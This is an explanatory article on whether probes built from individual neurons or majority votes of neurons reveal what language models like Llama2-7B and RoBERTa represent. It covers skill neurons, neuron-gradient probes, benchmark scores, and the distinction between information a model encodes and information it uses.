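# Do simple probes on individual neurons reveal what a language model represents, or artefacts of the probe?

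## Neurons, answer tokens and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and researchers want to know what information those numbers contain. One of their oldest tools is the probe, a small separate classifier that takes some of these numbers as input and learns to predict something about the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers presumably contained that information.

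Some probes use only one of the model's neurons, or take a vote among a handful. These probes can perform surprisingly well, sometimes far better than the model itself. It is much less clear whether their success reveals something about the model or only about the probe.

### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, then a feed-forward block processes each vector separately and adds its result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector at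 any layer as the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This running total is usually called the residual stream.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. The block takes a token's vector x and computes

FFN(x) = f(xK + b₁)V + b₂

K and V are matrices (tables of numbers), b₁ and b₂ are lists of numbers, and all four are fixed after training. The function f acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, f was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

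The formula is easier to follow one neuron at a time. K has one column for each neuron and V has one row for each neuron. Call them kᵢ and vᵢ for neuron number i. Then the block does this:

aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ + b₁ᵢ)

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b₂

The product x · kᵢ is large when x points in the direction of kᵢ, so kᵢ determines what the neuron reads. The resulting number aᵢ is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies vᵢ by the activation and adds the result to the token's vector, so vᵢ is what the neuron writes. An activation of 3 adds three times vᵢ, and an activation of zero adds nothing. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both define neurons this way. The letters K and V stand for "key" and "value" because many researchers think of the block as a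 kind of memory, in which the key detects a pattern and the value is what the block then retrieves. Llama2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each block and 352,256 in total.

The formula is a simplification for Llama2-7B. Like many recent models, it uses gated blocks, in which each neuron has two reading vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the activation as Swish(x · gᵢ) × (x · kᵢ), where gᵢ is the extra reading vector, called the gate, and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When x · gᵢ is large and positive, the activation has the same sign as x · kᵢ. A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly negative activation and subtract the vector it writes, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

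The definition of a neuron still applies to gated neurons. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines a gated neuron's activation as the one number that multiplies that neuron's own row of the output matrix. But this number can be negative, so "raising the activation" can now mean two things. Going from 1 to 2 adds more of the neuron's row, while going from −2 to −1 subtracts less of it.

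Here "neuron" means a unit inside the feed-forward block. Older studies often use the word for a coordinate, meaning one entry in the vector that a layer outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) works mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, an earlier model from Google, and counts each of the 768 coordinates of its word vectors as a neuron. A coordinate has no reading or writing vector of its own. It is one slot in the running total, and any number of attention modules and feed-forward neurons may have added to it. The standard-sized BERT also has 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer, four for every coordinate. A finding about one kind of unit therefore need not hold for the other.

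### From a vector to a one-word answer

After the last layer the model has to turn the vector at the final token into a prediction. It multiplies the vector by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, which has a column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, the logit. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe. If z(t) is the logit of token t, its probability is

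p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s))

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. To compare two tokens, only the difference between their logits matters, since

p(yes) / p(no) = exp(z(yes) − z(no))

When the logit for "yes" is one point higher than the logit for "no", "yes" is about 2.7 times as probable as "no", whatever the other logits are. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

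Logits can also be traced back to neurons. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the fact that a token's logit is the dot product of the final vector and that token's column in the unembedding matrix. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, so the logit can be split into each part's direct contribution. A neuron in an early layer also affects the logit indirectly, because later layers use its output.

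Free-form answers are hard to grade and to trace to particular neurons. A multiple-choice prompt avoids both problems because the model has to produce only one token. A good example is PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs for testing paraphrase recognition. Its makers scrambled words so that the two sentences in each pair look very similar whether or not they mean the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence says something was directed by Kamala Lopez and produced by Lopez and two others, and the second mentions the producers before the director.

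Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, show the model a pair of sentences and ask whether the second is a paraphrase of the first, to be answered with exactly "yes" or "no". For other tasks, they label the options with letters and ask for a letter. Both formats have a short list of possible answer tokens and one position in the text where the answer belongs. The model's own answer is the token on that list to which it gives the highest probability at that position.

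### Probes, from many weights to none

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) defines probing formally. The original model f turns an input x into intermediate values fₗ(x) at layer l. The probe is a second classifier g that uses fₗ(x) to predict a property z, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers first train the model and freeze it, so training the probe doesn't change it. They then run the model on labelled examples and train the probe on the resulting intermediate values.

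The usual choice for g is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs. For a yes/no property and a vector h of intermediate values, it computes

P(yes) = σ(h · w + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Statisticians call this logistic regression. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the same form without the constant. When there are more than two labels, each label gets its own set of weights and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write this version as softmax(Ah + b). A yes/no probe on one of BERT's word vectors has 768 weights to fit, one for each coordinate.

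Wang and colleagues use a much smaller probe, which reads one neuron and compares its activation with a threshold. The threshold is the neuron's average activation over the training examples. If the activation on a new example is above the threshold, the probe predicts one label, and otherwise the other. They then measure the probe's accuracy on separate examples. A neuron that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because its predictions can be reversed, so a neuron's score is its accuracy or one minus its accuracy, whichever is larger. They rank all the neurons by this score and call the top ones skill neurons.

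They take the neurons' activations at extra vectors placed in front of the text, not at the words of the text itself. They tune these vectors, called "soft prompts", for the task while the model stays frozen. For each neuron they keep the best soft-prompt position and average the result over five separately tuned sets of prompts.

In a majority-vote probe, several selected neurons each cast one equally weighted vote for an answer, and the probe picks the answer with the most votes. The probe learns from the training data only which neurons to include and which way to read each one. Zhao and colleagues base the votes on the neuron gradient, which is the change in an answer token's probability per unit change in the neuron's activation. Their simplest probe uses the sign of that gradient, called the neuron's polarity for the token. A neuron votes for an answer token if its polarity for that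 token matches the polarity it usually had for correct answers in training.

### Grading a probe

Choosing neurons is a form of learning even when there are no weights to fit, and with this many candidates some will look good by luck. If the outputs of all 352,256 neurons in Llama2-7B were random on fifteen yes/no questions, about twenty neurons would match all the correct answers or none of them. A researcher who saw only those questions would take these neurons for perfect predictors.

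The standard protection is to split the data three ways. Researchers rank the neurons on the training set, use the validation set to make the remaining choices, especially how many neurons should vote, and use the test set only for the final score. Zhao and colleagues try powers of two from 1 to 8,192 for the number of voting neurons. For almost every task, they use 8,000 questions, with 6,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. They also balance the correct answers, so a probe cannot beat chance by always giving the same answer.

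A probe's test score needs a baseline. Without one, as Belinkov points out with a hypothetical score of 87.8, we can't tell whether the score is high or low. The lowest baseline is random guessing, which gets 50% on a balanced yes/no task and 25% when there are four options. A more demanding one is the accuracy of the probed model's own answers to the same questions, which Zhao and colleagues call LM-Prob. It measures how often the answer token with the highest probability is the correct one.

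On the paraphrase task, with two solved examples in the prompt, Llama2-7B's own answer is right 52% of the time. On 1,000 test questions a coin-tosser's score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52% is hard to tell from guessing. Zhao and colleagues then let 16 of the model's neurons vote, and the vote is right 82% of the time. (They describe all their models as instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions, but the download link they give for Llama2-7B leads to the plain version. That may matter for how well it obeys a demand for "yes" or "no".)

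The gap has two possible explanations. The first is that the model holds information about whether the two sentences mean the same thing, but much of it doesn't reach the model's answer. If so, the probe has found something real, and a simple count over a few neurons is enough to recover it.

On the other reading, the 82% is an artefact of the probe's training, the selection of 16 neurons out of 352,256, regularities in the data or the yes/no format, and doesn't reflect what the neurons represent about the sentences. One reason to favour this reading is that the vote drew on up to 6,000 labelled pairs, while the model's own answer drew on the two in the prompt.

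Hewitt and Liang had already asked in 2019 whether a high score from a grammar probe means that the model's values encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Barez and colleagues still list this ambiguity as a problem of interpretation in 2026, chiefly for probes much more complicated than a vote. The two explanations can both be partly right, with some of the 30 points coming from the model and the rest from the probe.

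## How votes of single neurons pick an answer

The vote of 16 neurons answers 82% of the paraphrase questions correctly. Its 2022 forerunner used a single neuron. The older method measures how strongly a neuron responds to a text, while the newer one measures how much increasing the neuron's activation would change the answer. A neuron can score well on the first measure and badly on the second, because it may respond reliably to something that hardly affects the model's output.

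### One neuron and a threshold

Wang and colleagues worked with RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT that fills in missing words. They placed 127 soft prompts and a blank before each text, then tuned the prompts so that the model would fill the blank with the right label word. The label words were "Negative" and "Positive" for every two-way task, even telling business news from sports news. Prompt-tuning accuracy is the share of texts for which the model picks the right word with the tuned prompts, and it is the benchmark for a single neuron's accuracy.

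The neuron itself predicts one label when its activation at a soft-prompt position is above its training-set average, m, and the other label otherwise. If Acc is the share of validation examples it gets right, its score at that position, the "predictivity", is

Pred = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

Wang and colleagues take this maximum separately for each of their five sets of soft prompts and then average the results. A neuron could therefore score well even if its activation rises with favourable reviews in one run and falls with them in the next.

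The top neurons do remarkably well on most of the seven tasks (accuracies in percent):

| Task | Labels | Prompt tuning | Top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 2 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 2 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| QNLI, does the text answer the question? | 2 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| AG News, business or sports | 2 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia, company or athlete | 2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
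| MNLI, does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| Tweet, sentiment of tweets | 3 | 70.0 | 56.0 |

The two tasks with three labels don't really belong in a "top neuron" column. One threshold can only separate two groups, so Wang and colleagues split each of these tasks into two yes/no questions. For tweets, they ask whether the tweet is positive or negative, and whether it is neutral. They then take the best neuron for each question and train a logistic regression on the two activations. This gets 56.0% on tweets, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing but 14 points below prompt tuning. They describe the neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on all the tasks, which overstates the result on tweets. The number of labels can't fully explain this gap, since the same procedure is only two points below prompt tuning on MNLI, the other task with three labels.

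The data split is also a problem. The threshold m comes from the training set, but the neurons' accuracy and ranking both come from the validation set. By these definitions, the top neuron is chosen on the same examples used to score it. The validation set was also used to decide when to stop tuning the prompts.

Luck explains little of the best neuron's score. RoBERTa-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which makes about 4.7 million combinations of a neuron and a prompt position. If their predictions were all random on SST-2's 13,470 validation sentences, the best combination would reach a predictivity of about 52%, far below the actual 91.6%. Luck could still decide which of several good neurons ranks first and add a fraction of a point to its score. On IMDB, with 5,000 validation reviews, the standard error is about 0.4 points, as large as the neuron's lead over prompt tuning. The best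 neuron is therefore about as good as the tuned model on this task, but these results don't show that it is better.

The soft prompts are a bigger complication, because training adjusted nearly 100,000 numbers in them to draw the answer out of the model, whereas using the neuron requires setting only a threshold. When Wang and colleagues replaced the prompts with random vectors, the top neuron's accuracy fell to 78.1% on SST-2 and 76.7% on IMDB. With prompts written in ordinary words, it was 83.3% and 75.1%. They also tried the average and maximum activation over the words of the text, as earlier researchers had done, and found hardly any highly predictive neurons. Some of the information is therefore available without tuning, but the best scores depend on the tuned prompt as well as the neuron.

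In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the experiment on RoBERTa and extended it to T5, a Google model that processes its input with one stack of layers (the encoder) and generates its output with another. Both models have only a few highly predictive neurons for each task, mostly in the upper layers. RoBERTa's best neurons are roughly as accurate as the tuned RoBERTa model. T5's best neurons are as accurate as the tuned T5 model or slightly less so, perhaps because the method can only search the encoder.

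Ackermann and Ohmer also tried texts that other researchers had altered to mislead language models without changing the meaning. RoBERTa's accuracy on these dropped to between 37% and 45%. Almost every neuron had a higher predictivity than that, which is unsurprising because predictivity can't go below 50%. But the best neurons also beat the model on plain accuracy. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that the model may not rely on these neurons to make its prediction.

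A threshold works only when there are two labels to separate. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Yixiu Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025; the gradient votes come from Xin Zhao's group) removed that restriction by correlating each neuron's activation with any number one can compute for an example. The number can be a label or the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. They used a small model from Alibaba, Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters.

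On multiple-choice arithmetic, they took the neuron that best tracked the loss and looked at the ten questions with its lowest activations. All ten were multiplications that can be answered from the last digit alone. For example, the product of 56,510 and 52,373 must end in 0, so if every other option ends differently, there is no need to multiply. Someone who saw only the correlation might have called this an arithmetic neuron, but it tracks whether this shortcut is available. The correlations can also be modest. In a test of inference between sentences, the cut-off for the ten best neurons was a correlation of 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The team calls its results correlational and leaves cause and effect to later work.

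### Measuring how far a neuron moves the answer

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (2024), Song, He and colleagues had already used gradients to find task-specific neurons. Their method, Causal Gradient Variation with Special Tokens, concentrates on the tokens that matter most while the model handles a task. Zhao and colleagues went further and used the gradient itself as the vote, in a method they published at the ACL conference in Vienna in July 2025.

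They began with factual prompts rather than multiple-choice questions. For each model, they drew 1,000 prompts from a collection called MyriadLAMA, all of which the model completes correctly with a single token. They then shifted one neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to +10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token changed each time. This takes 100 runs of the model for one neuron, one prompt and one token.

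If Δa is the shift in activation and Δp the resulting change in probability, the points lie close to a straight line through zero:

Δp ≈ g × Δa

The slope g is the neuron gradient. Zhao and colleagues fit it by least squares, which for a line through zero means

g = Σ(Δa × Δp) / Σ(Δa²)

Suppose raising a neuron by 1 adds 0.0020 to the probability of the correct token, raising it by 2 adds 0.0041, and lowering it by 1 subtracts 0.0019. Multiplying each change in the neuron by the resulting change in probability and adding the products gives 0.0121. Dividing this by the sum of the squared changes in the neuron, which is 6, gives a slope of about 0.002. Each slope is specific to one neuron, one prompt and one token. A neuron has different slopes for different tokens, and its vote depends on comparing them.

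Zhao and colleagues count a neuron as linear on a prompt if the correlation between shift and change has an absolute value of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. By this standard, 94% of the neurons they checked in Llama2-7B are linear, as are 92% in Llama2-70B and between 88% and 96% in three versions of BERT. These percentages may not describe typical neurons because, according to a caption in the appendix, the 100 neurons checked per prompt were those with the largest gradients.

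The straight lines are less surprising than they may seem, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough stretch. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation, and it fits their observations. The correlation weakens when they make larger shifts or shift many neurons at once, and it is stronger in large models, where each neuron matters less. Even so, when they raised or lowered 4,096 neurons together by up to 0.5, the correlation stayed at 0.7 or more. Linearity makes it reasonable to describe a neuron's effect on a token with a single number, but it doesn't give that number a meaning, since a neuron with no interpretable role would also have a slope.

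Measuring slopes this way is impractical for a whole benchmark, because a single task with 8,000 yes/no questions would need more than 560 billion runs to cover Llama2-7B's 352,256 neurons. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, instead calculates the derivative of an output with respect to every internal number in one backward pass. Zhao and colleagues take this derivative, reverse its sign whenever the neuron's activation is negative, and call the result NeurGrad. Computing it takes 0.16 seconds on Llama2-7B, compared with 19 seconds for integrated gradients, an older technique that changes the neurons in many small steps.

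NeurGrad's estimates have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured slopes in each of the three BERT models, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B. In Llama2-7B, however, the correlation is 0.81, and the average error is slightly larger than that of integrated gradients. This matters because all 22 tasks of the benchmark were run on Llama2-7B. We can't tell from a correlation of 0.81 how often the estimate has the wrong sign, and one of the two voting methods uses only the sign.

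### Counting the votes

The simpler method is the Polar-Probe. In training it looks only at the correct answer to each question. For every neuron it counts how often the gradient for the correct token is positive and how often it is negative, and the more frequent sign becomes the neuron's usual polarity. Neurons with a more consistent sign rank higher. On a new question the probe works out each selected neuron's polarity for every possible answer and compares it with the usual one. If s(k, q, a) is the polarity of neuron k for answer token a on question q, and u(k) is its usual polarity, the probe picks

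answer(q) = the token a with the largest Σₖ 1[s(k, q, a) = u(k)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so the sum simply counts the neurons that match.

Half the correct answers on a yes/no task are "yes" and half are "no". A neuron that always raised "yes" and lowered "no" would be positive for the correct token on half the questions and negative on the other half, which would put it at the bottom of the consistency ranking. To rank high, a neuron has to change direction with the question, raising "yes" when "yes" is correct and "no" when "no" is correct, or doing the reverse just as reliably.

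Here is a vote with five invented neurons on a yes/no question. The gradients are in millionths.

| Neuron | Usual polarity | Gradient for "yes" | Gradient for "no" | Polar vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | +4 | −4 | yes |
| 2 | + | −1 | +1 | no |
| 3 | − | −3 | +3 | yes |
| 4 | − | −2 | +2 | yes |
| 5 | + | +1 | +5 | yes and no |

Neuron 3's gradient is usually negative for the correct answer, so its negative gradient for "yes" counts as a vote for "yes". Neuron 5's gradient is positive for both tokens, so it counts as a vote for each. The vote is four to two for "yes", which is therefore the probe's answer. The sizes of the gradients don't affect the count. Neurons 1 to 4 have gradients of opposite signs for the two tokens, as nearly all real neurons do on such questions.

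The Magn-Probe compares a neuron's gradients with each other instead of checking their signs. In training, it finds neurons whose gradient for the correct token is reliably the highest among the options, or reliably the lowest. On a new question, each neuron of the first kind casts one vote for the option with its highest gradient, and each neuron of the second kind casts one for the option with its lowest. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 5 vote for the highest and neurons 3 and 4 for the lowest. Neuron 5 now votes only for "no", because its gradient is 5 for "no" and 1 for "yes", and "yes" wins by three votes to two. Despite the probe's name, all votes count equally, however large or small the neuron's gradient.

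When a neuron's gradients for two options have opposite signs, the two methods must give the same result for that neuron, because the signs already show which gradient is higher. With four or five options the sign is coarse, because it can't distinguish between three options that all have negative gradients.

Both probes still need to know how many neurons should vote. The validation questions settle this and separate test questions supply the scores, which therefore don't have the problem that Wang and colleagues' top neurons have. (There is also a Tree-Probe, a random forest that can combine neurons in more complicated ways, and its perfect scores on several tasks are a puzzle of their own.)

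### Twenty-two tasks in one format

To run the probes on many kinds of question, Zhao and colleagues assembled MCEval8K, a benchmark of 22 tasks from existing datasets. The tasks fall into six groups: grammar, text classification, inference between sentences, facts, detection of problems such as made-up statements or toxic language, and tasks in several languages. Questions have two options in six of the tasks, three options in three tasks, four options in nine and five options in four. The questions can be downloaded from the *MCEval8K* page on Hugging Face.

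Some of the datasets had no answer options, so the team made them, using answers to other questions of the same kind as the wrong options. For example, a question about Bernard Tapie's native language comes with Dutch, Telugu, Russian and French. Every task has at least 8,000 questions except the one about social stereotypes, which has 4,230. In a four-option task, each letter is correct 1,500 times in the training set and 250 times in each of the validation and test sets.

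Balancing the answers doesn't help if the question is badly written. Zhao and colleagues' language-identification prompt, as printed, labels the five languages a, b, a, a, a. This may be a typo in the appendix, but if the model saw the same labels, its own answers on that task would be close to meaningless.

Each question appears in two versions. The zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question. The few-shot prompt adds one solved example for each option, so that every answer token appears once.

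### Scores on Llama2-7B and larger models

The following scores are for Llama2-7B, with 6,000 training questions per task. They are percentages of the test questions, with the number of voting neurons in brackets.

| Task | Guessing | Polar, zero-shot | Magn, zero-shot | Polar, few-shot | Magn, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 50 | 96.3 (8,192) | 96.5 (1,024) | 97.0 (64) | 96.9 (64) |
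| PAWS, paraphrases | 50 | 76.4 (128) | 79.2 (128) | 81.8 (16) | 82.1 (32) |
| FEVER, fact checking | 50 | 78.3 (32) | 76.1 (32) | 80.0 (1) | 80.3 (4) |
| AG News, four topics | 25 | 64.1 (32) | 69.0 (2) | 70.6 (64) | 68.9 (512) |
| MyriadLAMA, facts | 25 | 52.0 (4) | 57.6 (4) | 74.5 (256) | 75.3 (4,096) |
| CSQA, common sense | 20 | 34.9 (1) | 53.8 (16) | 61.8 (32) | 63.4 (8,192) |
| TempLAMA, year of a fact | 25 | 35.6 (4,096) | 36.4 (16) | 25.0 (1) | 41.1 (4) |

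The votes beat guessing almost everywhere, sometimes by a lot. The oddest result may be on FEVER, where a single neuron checks facts with 80% accuracy. The clearest failure is the Polar-Probe on TempLAMA, which scores exactly the same as guessing in the few-shot version. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the votes beat the model's own answers. On film reviews, Llama2-7B's few-shot answers are also right 97% of the time.

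The two probes compare much as one would expect from how they count votes. On the six tasks with two options, their few-shot scores never differ by more than 0.3 points, though the zero-shot gap reaches almost five points on a test of grammatical errors. On the other 16 tasks, the Magn-Probe averages higher, with 57% against 54% in the few-shot version and 50% against 43% in the zero-shot version.

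The numbers in brackets show that small committees can work well, but they don't reliably measure how many neurons a task requires. With 1,000 validation questions, several committee sizes will often score too closely to separate, and the choice between them is then down to chance. Zhao and colleagues note that the Magn-Probe chose hundreds or thousands of neurons for several factual tasks, and suggest that handling facts takes more diverse neurons. Their zero-shot results count against this. In those results, MyriadLAMA drops from 4,096 neurons to 4, common-sense questions from 8,192 to 16, and a multilingual set of facts from 512 to 4. Fact checking and TempLAMA are also factual tasks, and four neurons are enough for each of them in the few-shot version.

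The probes also work with far fewer than 6,000 labelled questions. Their accuracy keeps rising with more training data, but the gains slow after about 128 examples.

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama2-70B on one task from each of the six groups, using few-shot prompts and only 1,024 training questions to save computing time. The Magn-Probe scored 84.6% on paraphrases, up from 81.5% with the 7B model. The gains were larger on naming entity types (49.8% to 81.7%), news topics (70.2% to 82.4%) and common sense (63.9% to 76.3%). The 7B scores in this comparison differ by up to 1.3 points from the few-shot scores with 6,000 training questions, so the two sets shouldn't be mixed. The larger model's own answers also improved, so the vote's lead over them on paraphrases shrank from 29 points to less than seven.

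### Gradients against activations

Gradients cost more to obtain than activations, which appear whenever the model runs. It is fair to ask whether they are worth it.

Zhao and colleagues use gradients because, they argue, earlier work showed how much activations can represent but ignored how little they may influence the output. A gradient measures that influence by definition. It is also computed for a particular answer token, whereas an activation has the same value for every candidate answer.

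Whether activations or gradients work better for a probe may depend on the format of the questions. In the news task, "b" always means sports and "c" always means business, so a neuron that responds to words about matches and players predicts "b" directly, and the probe needs only its activation. In the factual questions, the letters change meaning each time. French is option "d" in the question about Tapie and could be "a" in the next. A neuron that responds strongly to French would therefore not help choose a letter, but a gradient for the token "d" is tied to that letter and, through the prompt, to the answer listed beside it. If this conjecture is right, activations should also do well on film reviews and star ratings, where the answer tokens keep the same meaning throughout.

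## What it takes for a neuron to represent something

Zhao and colleagues conclude from these scores that neuron gradients represent language skills. The strength of that claim depends on what "represent" means. Machine-learning researchers often call any number inside a network a representation, and in that sense the claim is true without any evidence from probes. Philosophers of cognitive science also require a representation to help explain why the system behaves as it does.

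In the strict sense, the claim about the paraphrase task is that the 16 voting neurons represent whether two sentences mean the same thing. To get there from an accuracy of 82%, one needs four premises:

1. The vote is accurate on new questions.
2. The accuracy doesn't come from the probe's training, the choice of neurons or the data.
3. The neurons carry information about the question, not only a copy of the answer the model is about to give.
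4. The model uses that information.

The 82% accuracy on new questions shows that the pattern extends beyond the training examples, because the test questions weren't used to choose the neurons and luck can't explain the score. But new questions may also come with a different prompt. Zhao and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the paraphrase prompt and tried neurons chosen on one version on the others. These neurons did about as well as neurons chosen for the new version when only the instructions or the solved examples differed, but much worse when the answer words differed.

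A vote can pass such tests and still be an artefact of its training or of the choice of neurons. Researchers use control tasks to check for artefacts of training. The questions may also contain a shortcut. Barez and colleagues mention that common and rare words tend to be different parts of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may be detecting word frequency instead. A fresh test set from the same source won't expose this, because the shortcut works there too.

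Even without any such flaw, the vote might only reflect the model's answer. If the model is usually right, a neuron that is active whenever the model is about to output "yes" predicts the correct label well, but it adds no information about the sentences beyond that answer. This could be happening on film reviews, where the vote and the model are both right 97% of the time. On paraphrases, a copy of the model's answers would be right only 52% of the time, so the vote must contain other information.

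A probe's extra accuracy over the model's answers could still come from the model's answer probabilities. For example, a model might always prefer "yes", but give it a probability of 90% when the sentences match and 60% when they don't. If half the pairs match, the model's answers are right half the time, but a cut-off of 75% would classify every pair correctly.

*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a way to make the third premise exact. Researchers train one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with the neurons' values N. The gain in performance estimates

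I(N → Z | B) = H(Z | B) − H(Z | B, N)

where Z is the correct label and H is the uncertainty that remains for a probe of the chosen kind. If B is the model's answer probabilities, neurons that merely copy them score zero. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies the idea to numerical targets and divides the gain by the headroom, which is how much better than the baseline one could do with the full input.

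If all the information a neuron carries about the question reaches the answer probabilities, the neuron adds no information beyond them and also scores zero. A positive gain therefore supports the third premise, but a gain of zero doesn't refute it.

The fourth premise is false if the neurons contain the information but it doesn't affect the answer. A probe score, however high, can't show whether it does. Testing that requires changing the neurons and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

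### Encoded and used

Let Z again be the correct label and a the neuron's activation, both varying across the questions of a task. The neuron encodes the label if the mutual information between them is above zero:

I(Z; a) = H(Z) − H(Z | a) > 0

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(Z | a) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On a balanced yes/no task, H(Z) is 1 bit. A vote that is right 82% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, reduces this uncertainty by about 0.32 bits. In practice, researchers test whether a probe of a stated kind beats chance on new questions.

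Encoding is an easy standard to meet, since even a person's heart rate encodes their excitement. A high probe score also doesn't measure how much a property matters inside the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. As the paper points out, these scores measure what information can be decoded, not how much either property shapes the model's internal values.

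The model uses a neuron's information about a label if changing that information, and nothing else, changes the model's answers to fit the new label. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is high for pairs of sentences that match and low for pairs that don't. A researcher gives the model a pair that doesn't match, but replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a matching pair. If the model uses the neuron's information, it should now lean towards "yes".

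Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both properties on single neurons. Another team had asked GPT-4 to describe what neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to, and Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons with especially high-scoring descriptions. The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the examples that activated them fitted the descriptions. Huang and colleagues then swapped the neurons' activations between prompts. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation from a prompt about another year should change the model's answer to match that year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles their descriptions implied.

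Antverg and Belinkov also found that encoded and used information differ. But the two can go together. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes can work out the state of the board from its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the possibility that these probes rely on information the model ignores. It rejects that possibility because edits to the encoded board changed the model's moves as expected. (Those probes read whole vectors, not single neurons.)

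Gradient votes complicate both definitions. A neuron's gradient depends on everything between the neuron and the output, and the model doesn't compute it when producing an answer. A neuron could have the same activation on every question, and so encode nothing about the correct answer, while the sign of its gradient still predicts that answer. This can happen if later layers use the activation differently from question to question.

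For a model to use a neuron's information about a property, the neuron's activation must both vary with the property and influence the model's output. Gradients measure only the influence, so they cannot establish use on their own.

### Hard cases

A neuron can track the correct label perfectly without affecting the model's answer. Such a neuron encodes the label, but the model doesn't use it. These neurons are common. In the last layer of a language model, a neuron's activation at any token before the final one cannot affect the answer, because the model computes the answer from the final token's vector and no later layer can move information between tokens.

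*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes something similar in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes can read the count from the vectors for the parts of the image that show objects, but replacing those vectors doesn't change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them changes the prediction even though probes recover little of the count.

A probe on activations would rank the neuron whose output the model never uses near the top. A gradient vote offers some protection against this error because that neuron's gradient is zero. The protection is weak, though, because the Polar-Probe gives a gradient of one billionth the same weight as one of one thousandth.

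A fall in accuracy after ablating a neuron is not enough to show that the model uses information from it. A neuron might raise support for "yes" by the same amount on every input, which affects the answer but encodes nothing about the question. If the rest of the model is biased towards "no" and this neuron offsets the bias, removing it could turn every answer into "no" and reduce accuracy to 50%. One also has to check whether the effect of ablation depends on the question. In this example it doesn't, because support for "yes" falls by the same amount whether "yes" is right or wrong.

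A last-layer neuron that only carries out an earlier decision is harder to classify. It encodes the label if the model is usually right, and changing it changes the answer as predicted. By the definitions above, the model uses its information. But the neuron has no information about the sentences beyond that decision, so it fails the third premise while passing the fourth.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) separates representations that describe how things are from those that direct what should happen, and discusses only the descriptive kind. The last-layer neuron might represent an instruction, such as "output yes", which differs from representing that two sentences match.

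One could distinguish neurons that describe the sentences from neurons that drive the output by instructing the model to answer "no" when the sentences match. The first kind should still follow the sentences' meaning, while the second should follow the answer word. Zhao and colleagues' neurons worked less well with new answer words, which suggests that many of them drive the output. This isn't proof, because each gradient is measured for a particular answer token, and that alone could make a vote less accurate.

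Redundant neurons are a problem for the definition of use. Suppose two neurons each raise the logit of "yes" by 2 points, and 1 point is enough to make "yes" the answer. Removing either neuron leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that checks only the answer would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither. Measuring the logits instead solves this case, but it doesn't help if later layers compensate for the loss, because then the logits may not change either. Researchers would then have to remove the neurons together, or measure the effect before the later layers compensate.

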